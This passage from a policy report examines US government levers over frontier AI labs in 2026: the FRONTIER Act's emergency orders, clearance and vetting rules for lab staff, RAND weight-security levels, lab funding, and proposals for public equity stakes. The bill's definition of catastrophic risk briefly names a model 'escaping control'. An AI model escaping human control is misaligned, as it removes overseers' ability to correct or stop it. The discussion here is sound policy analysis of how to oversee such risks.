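The accord points away from licensing, since it makes each company responsible for its own models. The framework at least lets officials examine models before release. The two can coexist, and Google announced early access for the government the day after the signing. But the accord doesn't settle what happens when a company thinks a model is safe and the government disagrees. It also resembles the voluntary commitments that labs made to the Biden White House in 2023, so on paper the companies' obligations have barely changed in three years, even though their models have become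 far more dangerous.

### Turning review into law

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must file a disclosure statement, publish a safety plan and have an outsider audit whether they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor reports to both the company and the department at least every six months.

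The bill does not require approval for each launch. A developer must publish a report on a new model's risks by the day it releases the model, but doesn't have to wait for a response. The developer cannot lawfully operate without the disclosure statement, but that is essentially a form and a fee, and the bill gives officials no discretion to refuse it.

The bill would control releases mainly through emergency orders, with which the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing certain crimes without human oversight,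 or escaping control.

| | Commerce's order of June 2026 | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Anthropic received no details in the letter | Written basis, with a copy to Congress within three days |
| Time limit | None | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Hearing | None | Decision within 30 days of the company's application |
| Use inside the lab | American staff could continue | Commerce can suspend it |
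| Penalty | Threat of criminal charges | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

Anthropic would have had a good case against such an order in June. In the company's tests, weaker models had found the same flaws, so the government would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk.

The bill might not have got Anthropic into court any sooner. The first order under it is a provisional 45-day one, and courts can hear only constitutional challenges to it until the secretary issues a final order. The June order lasted 18 days, and a secretary who withdrew a suspension that quickly under the bill might never have to defend it before a judge. The company would at least get a hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to produce the evidence.

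The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision appears to be a response to the use of export law. However, it might not cover a restriction based on the danger of military-intelligence use abroad, one of the reasons Lutnick gave in June, if a future secretary cited that danger without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent.

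The bill's rules on internal use are probably a bigger change than anything it does about launches. Executive Order 14409 may not cover a model that a lab never plans to release, but the bill requires large developers to send the government a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials would have learned something about models like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", though a summary written by the lab is a poor substitute for testing the model. In exchange, the bill stops states from imposing their own rules on how developers disclose, audit and report these risks.

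Conner regards the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the kind of law he wants.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed going further. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would apply when a lab starts to rely on the model, even if the lab never sells it. By then, the model may already be speeding up the lab's research. He opposes a general pause.

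In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable when the proposal comes from the head of a leading lab. Resident evaluators and outside tests would cost a small company proportionately more, though size thresholds like Obernolte's would remove much of that problem. The existing framework is arguably more open to the same complaint, since the three leading labs commented on a draft that their smaller competitors have never seen.

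### The reading for approval of releases

The United States scores 2 for *approval of releases* in December 2026. At the government's request, labs give officials early access to models, and OpenAI delayed a public launch. The score had reached 3 in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence and Fable 5 could not return until Lutnick lifted the requirement.

The score of 2 depends heavily on the GPT-5.6 case. If labs now show officials their models but still launch on the day they had planned, the practice is closer to the false alarm described at the start than to a real shift. A score of 4 would require a law that makes labs wait for approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would not do that, although each emergency order under it would score 3. Amodei's plan would come closer, but its strongest controls apply earlier, to training and internal use.

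## Security clearances and nationality limits for lab staff

A government can influence what a lab is able to build by deciding who may work there, and it can apply that power to individual researchers. Reviewing a finished model gives it some say only over the launch. American officials already decide who may handle state secrets, but they have no general power over who does frontier research, because most of that research is not classified.

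### How a clearance works

A security clearance is a federal agency's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a leak would do. Access to some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), requires further approval. Even a cleared person may see only the information their job requires.

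People need a sponsor to apply for a clearance. An agency sponsors its own staff, and a company can sponsor its engineers once it has a facility clearance. The company can get one only if an agency or a cleared contractor wants it for classified work. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and officials weigh the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and debt. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

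With rare and limited exceptions, only U.S. citizens qualify for a security clearance. The government can also suspend or revoke a clearance. The holder can usually appeal within the government but is unlikely to win in court, because the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have mostly declined to question agencies' decisions since.

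An engineer who installs Claude on a classified network and then loses a clearance can go back to commercial work. If frontier research required a clearance, losing it would end that person's career at every American lab, including labs that wanted to keep them. A general clearance requirement would therefore be a strong sign of a shift toward government. The state would choose the workforce without owning any shares or chips, though the know-how would still belong to the companies and their staff.

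Nuclear weapons work has a full clearance system. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Energy Department controls access mainly through its Q clearance, roughly equal to Top Secret. Contractors run the weapons laboratories and employ the designers, but a designer without a Q clearance cannot do the work for any employer. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and that ended his government work. This system scores 4 on the six-step scale.

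### Cleared engineers, reservists and former officials

The labs do not appear to publish how many of their staff hold clearances. Some Anthropic staff must hold them, because the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and the government has to clear the senior managers who control such a facility. Nothing public suggests that the researchers who train Claude need clearances too.

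A more visible link is Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit for technology executives. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) announced that four of them would be sworn in as lieutenant colonels on 13 June 2025: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024. They serve part-time and keep their civilian careers. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would advise on broad matters such as how to recruit and train people with technical skills.

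Three more tech executives joined in June 2026: one from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and one who had worked in Facebook's early AI research group and later at Reddit. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first four had worked on munitions supply data, investment in the Army's factories, and strategy for autonomous systems and defense against drones. The Army gets advice from these officers, and the companies perhaps get influence or goodwill, but the arrangement doesn't give the Army a say in whom OpenAI or Meta hires.

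Former officials on company boards are similarly weak evidence. OpenAI's directors have included Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman who left the board in 2023, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who joined in June 2024, four months after stepping down as head of the NSA. Such directors bring contacts and knowledge of how foreign spies work, but they owe legal duties to the company and no longer take orders from the state.

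### Spies and the labs' own precautions

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national who had joined the company in 2025. He is accused of hiding a secret recording device in a conference room (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The accusation has not been proven. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some former employees were not surprised. Five people said that staff had complained about security even before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

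The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, is clearer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the computing systems Google uses to train its AI.

The labs have responded by hiring former counterintelligence officers. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine employees for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, and puts the pay for former intelligence officers at $500,000. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). These hires bring experience of government vetting, but they work for the labs, which decide what to do with their findings.

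### What RAND would ask of staff

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known plan for protecting frontier models, sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the labs and the security industry.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
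| 2 | Opportunistic outsiders | Training and practice at spotting fake emails; no defense against insiders |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A program like the government's own for classified data; stricter monitoring of people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests |
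| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Protection equal to that for Top Secret/SCI material |

Level 3 also limits how many people can have access to the weights. At most 100 could run their own code on them through an interface that restricts output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to limit access. Some thought weights could not be safe unless only a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

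For people with direct access to weights at level 4, RAND models its rules on the military's reliability program for staff who handle nuclear weapons. RAND also recommends vetting investors. But the personnel rules for levels 3 and 4 contain no nationality test, and the lab would apply them itself. In 2024, RAND thought that no lab could reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. If "equal to Top Secret" meant copying the government's rules on people as well as on buildings and computers, nearly all non-citizens would lose access.

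The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) shows how far a lab might get in vetting staff on its own. It sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. People in the lowest tier get basic checks, while vetting for the top two includes interviews with candidates and their referees. Only people in the highest tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and only in pairs. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but this does not mean that they endorse the standard.

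Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of private vetting the strongest practical imitation of a government clearance. The main difference is that the company grants it. A lab could therefore put its researchers through something very like a Top Secret investigation without this being a sign that capability is moving to the government. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough against an enemy that might spend $1 billion on one operation, and suggest that labs may need classified contracts or a new law to get government help.

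Both plans protect weights better than they protect know-how, which is harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give away a valuable training method. A lab can limit access to the weights to 100 people, but its ordinary researchers need to know the methods they are improving. Protecting those methods against the strongest states could require intensive vetting, separate facilities and limits on travel and remote work, some of it with government support. If Washington ever requires clearances for ordinary researchers, it will more likely be because of what they know than because they have access to weights.

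### Proposals in Washington

Before the executive order of June 2026, administration officials made the most far-reaching proposal, which was to bar foreign employees of American labs from using frontier models. Industry objections kept this out of the order. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) relays that account from the news site The Information. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic then imposed much the same bar on two models.

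In the week before the letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting."

Labs have a practical reason to accept government vetting. If a Californian employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, state law requires the employer to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and to offer a copy of the report. That is a problem when the employer is trying to find out whether the candidate is a spy. If the government did the checking, it could keep the evidence and send the lab only a recommendation. This would reduce friction, as Just Security says, but a lab would find it hard to ignore a warning from the FBI, and the rejected researcher would struggle to answer it. Officials could end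 up choosing some of a lab's staff, even though the lab joined the program voluntarily.

Other proposals would go further in the same direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for government agencies to formally sponsor clearances for lab staff, and for labs to build similar systems for unclassified work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a national program to reach RAND's highest security level. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the federal government to treat lab security as a national responsibility rather than a business decision. These proposals all come from outside government and score 0.

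Congress has addressed the question only in part. An intelligence authorization act required an AI Security Playbook that covers insider threats and clearances, according to ClearanceJobs, but the playbook would be guidance and would not bind labs. Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access by nationals of hostile countries to the government's national laboratories, where Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits in the 2025 fiscal year (IANS, *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny*, 2026). The bill might affect who can use Lux and the government's other AI machines, but it targets public laboratories, not companies such as Anthropic.

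### Would a citizenship rule be worth it?

The best argument for excluding some nationalities is that foreign governments can coerce their citizens. An honest Chinese researcher in San Francisco may have parents in Shanghai, and a 2017 Chinese law, which the two senators cite, obliges citizens to help the state's intelligence services. A background check can find debts and lies, but it cannot predict how someone would respond if officials visited their family. The Ding case shows that insiders are a real danger, and a ban on Chinese nationals would have kept him out of Google.

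Such a ban would not have kept out the Saudi employee of OpenAI, though a citizens-only rule would have. Neither measure would have stopped Theodore Hall, a New Yorker who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Neither measure would stop hackers, who can steal a cleared employee's password as easily as anyone else's.

Limiting lab jobs to citizens would exclude a large share of leading AI researchers in the United States. Roughly 70 percent of them were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to Just Security, which cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. The rule would exclude fewer than that, since the 70 percent includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied overseas. If half of the 70 percent are citizens, which is only a guess, the rule would still exclude about a third of the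 country's leading researchers.

A rule aimed at China alone would exclude fewer people, but it would still affect many of the best researchers. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. It also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. If both figures describe the same group, more than a quarter of the researchers publishing at these conferences were educated in China and work in the United States. Some are now Americans. Many work at universities, so the share at the labs could be higher or lower.

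China is also the most likely place for many of them to go, and it recruits actively. The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program.

Just Security therefore recommends vetting staff according to what they can access. Defense contractors and chipmakers already do this through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology. Most lab employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models or tests them for weapons knowledge would face questions about travel, money and contacts in certain countries, and the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards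 would face the most scrutiny. Some exclusions would remain, because export law offers no general exception for Chinese nationals. Each one who needs controlled technology needs an individual licence, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for military technical data.

On present evidence, it seems better to apply strict limits only to the hundred or so people with access to the model weights. This would provide much of the security with few drawbacks, while a rule for all researchers would drive away the people whose knowledge it was meant to protect. The case for a broader rule would be stronger if spies were getting most of their information from ordinary researchers, but there are too few public cases to tell.

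### The reading for staff clearances

The United States scores 1 for *clearance rules for staff* in December 2026, because officials have considered barring foreign employees from frontier models and the administration has offered to help with vetting. The score would rise to 2 if labs accepted this help at the government's request, but no lab has publicly said it has. From 12 to 30 June the score was 3, because the order against Anthropic also covered its foreign employees.

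A standing rule has required clearances for classified contract work for decades. That would score 4, but the rule covers only people who handle classified information. OpenAI or Anthropic could give up its classified contracts and continue training frontier models with uncleared staff from any country.

A government contract could extend clearance requirements to staff who also work on a lab's commercial models. The D.C. Circuit has already accepted that Anthropic's influence over future versions of Claude is a security risk to the Pentagon. An official who shares that concern might want to know who trains those versions, and could make clearances for the training team a condition of the next purchase. If a lab uses one team for both its military and its commercial models, almost all of its key staff would then need clearances.

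## Private funding, public money and proposed government stakes

A frontier lab pays for each model long before it can sell it. It buys computing for experiments and the final training run, and signs leases on unfinished data centers. By the time the model goes on sale and starts to earn the money back, the lab is already paying for the next one. Google can cover the gap from its other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have always needed investors.

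If those investors withdrew, a lab could cut its research and rely on revenue from the models it already sells, though it would soon fall behind the frontier. It could also look for a richer company to buy it, or ask the government for a loan, a guarantee or a takeover. Most labs would probably try to find a private buyer first. The signpost therefore matters most in a general collapse, when richer companies would also be in trouble and the government might be the only lender or buyer left.

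### How healthy is the funding?

Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than two and a half times the $109 billion invested in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. These totals cover money that investors put into AI companies, so they leave out most of what Google or Amazon spends on its own data centers.

OpenAI's accounts are the most worrying. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. In December, Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The two flat months could be a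 pause between products, but the company's spending plans would make a long pause hard to sustain.

Companies other than the AI labs owe much of the debt behind the data centers. A cloud company or specialist builder borrows the money for a site, and its lenders rely on a lab's promised rent. In November 2025, the Financial Times counted almost $100 billion of borrowing by OpenAI's partners, including loans still under negotiation. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most frontier labs have a debt-to-income ratio that few other industries would tolerate, though they give no figure. They cite a Bank for International Settlements bulletin on the AI boom's shift from cash to debt. The larger danger may be that a lab stops paying rent and its landlords then cannot repay their lenders.

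Anthropic's share sale is evidence against a shift from companies to governments. On 19 November 2026 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it on 4 December, Fortune reported.

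That is a very strong result for a company whose government had called it a security risk nine months earlier. But $81 billion would cover only about a tenth of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Mowshowitz counted in Anthropic's prospectus. The company will need rapid sales growth, more investors or both.

Investors now seem to be choosing between labs more than abandoning them. If OpenAI ran short of money while Anthropic could still raise it, OpenAI's staff and customers could move there, and the US government would have less reason to intervene.

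### The "backstop"

The idea of federal support for the labs' borrowing became a public dispute in November 2025. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company hoped to pay for its chips with help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make the financing possible.

Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. The lender takes less risk, so it charges less interest and will finance more of the purchase. On $100 billion of debt, an interest rate two percentage points lower would save $2 billion a year. A guarantee is especially valuable for AI chips because nobody knows how long they will stay useful, and a lender that seizes four-year-old chips might not get much for them. The government spends nothing unless the borrower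 defaults, so a guarantee looks cheaper than it is.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. (He added that he did not think anyone had really asked for a bailout.)

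Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. In the same post he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Its annualised revenue at the time was a little over $20 billion. Revenue has more than doubled since then but is less than a third of the average annual commitment.

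In a letter to the White House the previous month, OpenAI had also proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. The credit would cover much of the cost of a data center without giving the government a stake or a say in it. Sacks's refusal of bailouts did not rule out subsidies of this kind.

His argument about replacement is sound when one lab makes bad decisions, but it would be much less useful if all five companies lost their funding at once, for instance because banks stopped lending against data centers.

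### Intel and other federal shareholdings

By then the administration had already become a large shareholder in a technology company. In August 2025 it in effect exchanged promised subsidies for 9.9 percent of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, in a deal worth $8.9 billion. Intel said the $8.9 billion consisted of $5.7 billion in grants awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips.

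The terms gave the government very little power. It got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. It could buy another 5 percent at a fixed price, but only if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, which would make the holding worth about $44 billion.

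U.S. Steel is a more forceful precedent. To win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, the company gave the White House a golden share with a veto over plant closures and certain other decisions, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The administration has since used it to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. It paid nothing for the golden share but has more say in U.S. Steel's decisions than in those of Intel, where it spent billions on its stake.

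Officials have also taken stakes in companies that mine rare earths or build quantum computers. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, writes that in 2025 Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments that usually holds the proceeds of a windfall such as oil. Norway's fund is worth well over $2 trillion. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to fill such a fund unless companies gave it shares.

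### Bernie Sanders's half

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill's summary describes a one-time tax of 50 percent of a company's equity, paid into the fund in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and they would have 90 days to comply. A company such as Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest so that the public received half of the AI business only.

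A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress provides, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The main difference from the Intel deal is that Sanders wants control as well as money.

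Sanders's office expects a fund worth $7 trillion to pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American, which matches the promised dividend. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares. The money would therefore have to come from dividends the companies pay. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so to give the public $350 billion they would have to pay the other owners $350 billion too. The total of $700 billion is close to what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. OpenAI would have to pay dividends while losing money. Sanders acknowledged that many of these firms are not profitable, but the plan includes no good solution to this problem.

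The estimate of $7 trillion is also uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion. The senator's figure probably covers many more firms, since his definition includes computing infrastructure and robotics. The article also calls the tax a confiscation and cites the constitutional rule that government must pay for property it takes. Courts seldom treat a tax as a taking, but they have not had to rule on one that transfers half of an industry's shareholder votes.

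Those votes might give the commission less control than they appear to. Anthropic has a single founders' share that outvotes all the others, and it is unclear how the Treasury would collect half of it. Half of the other shares would give the commission about 25 percent of the vote, and the company's trust would still elect most of the board.

The bill had little chance of passing because Republicans controlled Congress. It also barred using the fund to bail out AI companies, so it would not have made the government their lender of last resort.

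### Trump's "partnership" and OpenAI's offer

Trump liked the general idea. On 5 June, after Sanders had announced his plan but thirteen days before he introduced the bill, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that he wanted something that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Trump thought his voters and Sanders's were not far apart on economics. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets. On 10 June, Trump said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

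Altman had suggested government shareholdings first, pitching them to Trump in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS cited in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In the first week of June 2026, he spent nearly an hour with Sanders and told him that he supported public equity but not at 50 percent.

OpenAI had published a milder proposal in April for a Public Wealth Fund, which would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". Such a fund could buy small stakes across the stock market and would give the state no special position at any lab.

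On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Under the plan, every leading American lab would give the same share, and the money might go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. The newspaper described the talks as conceptual, according to Tom's Hardware. NBC Palm Springs could not establish whether rival developers supported the plan (*OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*, 2026).

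The timing of the offer raised suspicion because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 to the public. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes the offer as a payment to avoid attack, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it read like a "political move". Altman first pitched the idea more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so he did not invent it to get the model approved, though he may still have hoped the offer would help.

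As of early December 2026, no agreement to transfer shares in a frontier lab to the federal government is publicly known. A deal would probably need action by Congress. The Intel purchase used money that Congress had already provided under the CHIPS Act, and no similar funding exists for the labs. Officials might be able to accept shares as a gift, but they could not pay the proceeds to households without an appropriation.

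Some public bodies own a little of Anthropic. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to gain from the company's share sale. These plans are ordinary investors, so their holdings do not count as a shift of AI capability to governments.

### What would 5 percent buy?

OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued the company at $852 billion, the latest valuation with a firm figure. A 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $125 to each of about 340 million Americans. If a fund held the stake and paid out 5 percent of its value a year, as the senator's fund would, each person would get about $6 a year. By comparison, Alaska paid its residents $1,000 each in 2025.

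The value of a stake could change quickly. In July, Deutscher put 5 percent of Anthropic at $48.25 billion. The same stake would have been worth about $108 billion at the 4 December share price, but much less two weeks earlier.

OpenAI would receive no cash for the shares it gave away, so the plan would not rescue the company. It would make OpenAI's other shareholders poorer and would not help pay for its next model.

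A stake in OpenAI would give the government little voting power. Ordinary shares might give it 5 percent of the vote on matters such as a merger, but OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's whole board when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If the terms matched those of its Intel stake, the government would also promise to vote with that board.

The government would not learn much from holding shares in OpenAI either. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets shareholders with a proper reason inspect certain corporate records, such as board minutes, but not training code or an unreleased model. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and in Delaware a holder of 2 percent of the shares may sue to enforce that duty. This is a real power, but courts would probably defer to the directors,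 and the government already has stronger ways to influence them.

If a government took a stake in an AI company, the model weights would still belong to the company. A shareholder owns a claim on the company, not a portion of its files. The know-how would be even harder for a government to obtain this way, because the employees who hold it have no contract with the shareholders.

| Arrangement | Say over the lab | Weights and know-how |
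|---|---|---|
| 5 percent on Intel's terms | Practically none | Stay with the lab |
| 5 percent with ordinary votes | Small | Stay with the lab |
| Golden share like U.S. Steel's | A veto over listed decisions | Stay with the lab, though a veto could stop it from moving them |
| Bernie Sanders's 50 percent | Large at most companies | Stay with the lab, though the commission could press for access |
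| Turning the lab into a public agency | Complete | Pass to the state, if enough staff remain |

### The case for public ownership

Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should in fairness own AI models because companies built them from humanity's collective work. It adds that taxpayers who rescue the industry after a crash should get the companies in return, unlike in the 2008 financial crisis. The second argument is stronger because anyone who funds a failing company normally expects to own it, regardless of who deserves credit for the training data.

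Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a fuller plan that depends on the same condition. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn a steady profit, because models are expensive to train, newer ones replace them within months, and open competitors give away products that are nearly as good. If the market reached that conclusion, they would split each company in two. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centers and charge regulated fees.

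Unlike the 5 percent offer, their plan would give the state capability as well as ownership. It is also the plan most likely to lose staff, because it would match pay to the civil service and let anyone who objects leave. The new laboratories would train only on licensed data, limit the size of training runs according to public benefit, and give up on AGI. They might serve the public well but fall behind the frontier.

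There is also a tension in Schneier and Sanders's argument. If free models are almost as good and people can run many of them on their own machines, the public would lose much less from OpenAI's closure than they suggest. The case for saving the labs is strongest if they have something their open competitors lack, such as the unreleased models that can prove famous theorems. But a company with such models has a better chance of making money.

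Covering OpenAI's operating loss at the third quarter's pace would cost about $44 billion a year, nearly a quarter of what the White House requested for federal research in all fields in 2026. The essay was published in the summer, when AI shares were falling, and Anthropic's offering has since made the failure it describes seem less imminent.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take over AI companies, without waiting for a failure and without compensating their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men. He points out that people inside the labs share his fear, including Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

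The act no longer allows the government to seize property, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for it if it did. Ackerman's argument about danger deserves more attention than his legal argument. If a technology could kill everyone, it is hard to defend leaving it to companies that compete to build it fastest. But this only shows that somebody should be able to stop them, and a regulator with the power to block training could do that without owning a share. Ackerman also complains that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but nationalization would complete that process unless a very different government carried it out.

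### The case against

Sacks makes that objection from the right. He thinks public ownership would speed up a fusion of companies and government that has already begun, and he fears a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. His worry applies much more to full government control than to a passive shareholding.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to both. He argues that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would start choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and companies would compete to please them instead of their customers. He expects the United States to lose its technological lead as a result. Because AI systems also produce speech, he fears that an administration with a stake would pressure companies over how their models describe it.

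His best evidence is the Illinois steel plant, where a government with a special share overruled a business decision, apparently for a political reason. A similar veto could prevent a lab from closing a data center in a swing state.

Thierer's historical example fits less well. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to the agency that set airline routes and fares, and Kahn found it so protective of the existing airlines that he helped abolish it. But the agency owned no airlines, so the example is a warning about any regulator that feels responsible for an industry's health. It applies to the secret review framework of August 2026 whether or not the government buys shares.

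The most practical objection is conflicts of interest. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the media company, argued in July that a regulator who becomes an investor has a reason to care about profits, and he predicted cronyism (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make George Orwell*). Axios made the same point about release decisions. Suppose the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI in July and officials thought another month of testing would cut the company's value by a tenth. The delay would then have cost the public fund about $4.3 billion. Officials might still have ordered the delay, but they would have had to explain the loss.

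If a government took an equal share of every leading lab, as Altman suggested, it would not be tempted to favour one of them, but it would still be tempted to protect the whole group from newcomers, open models and strict rules. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want this protection.

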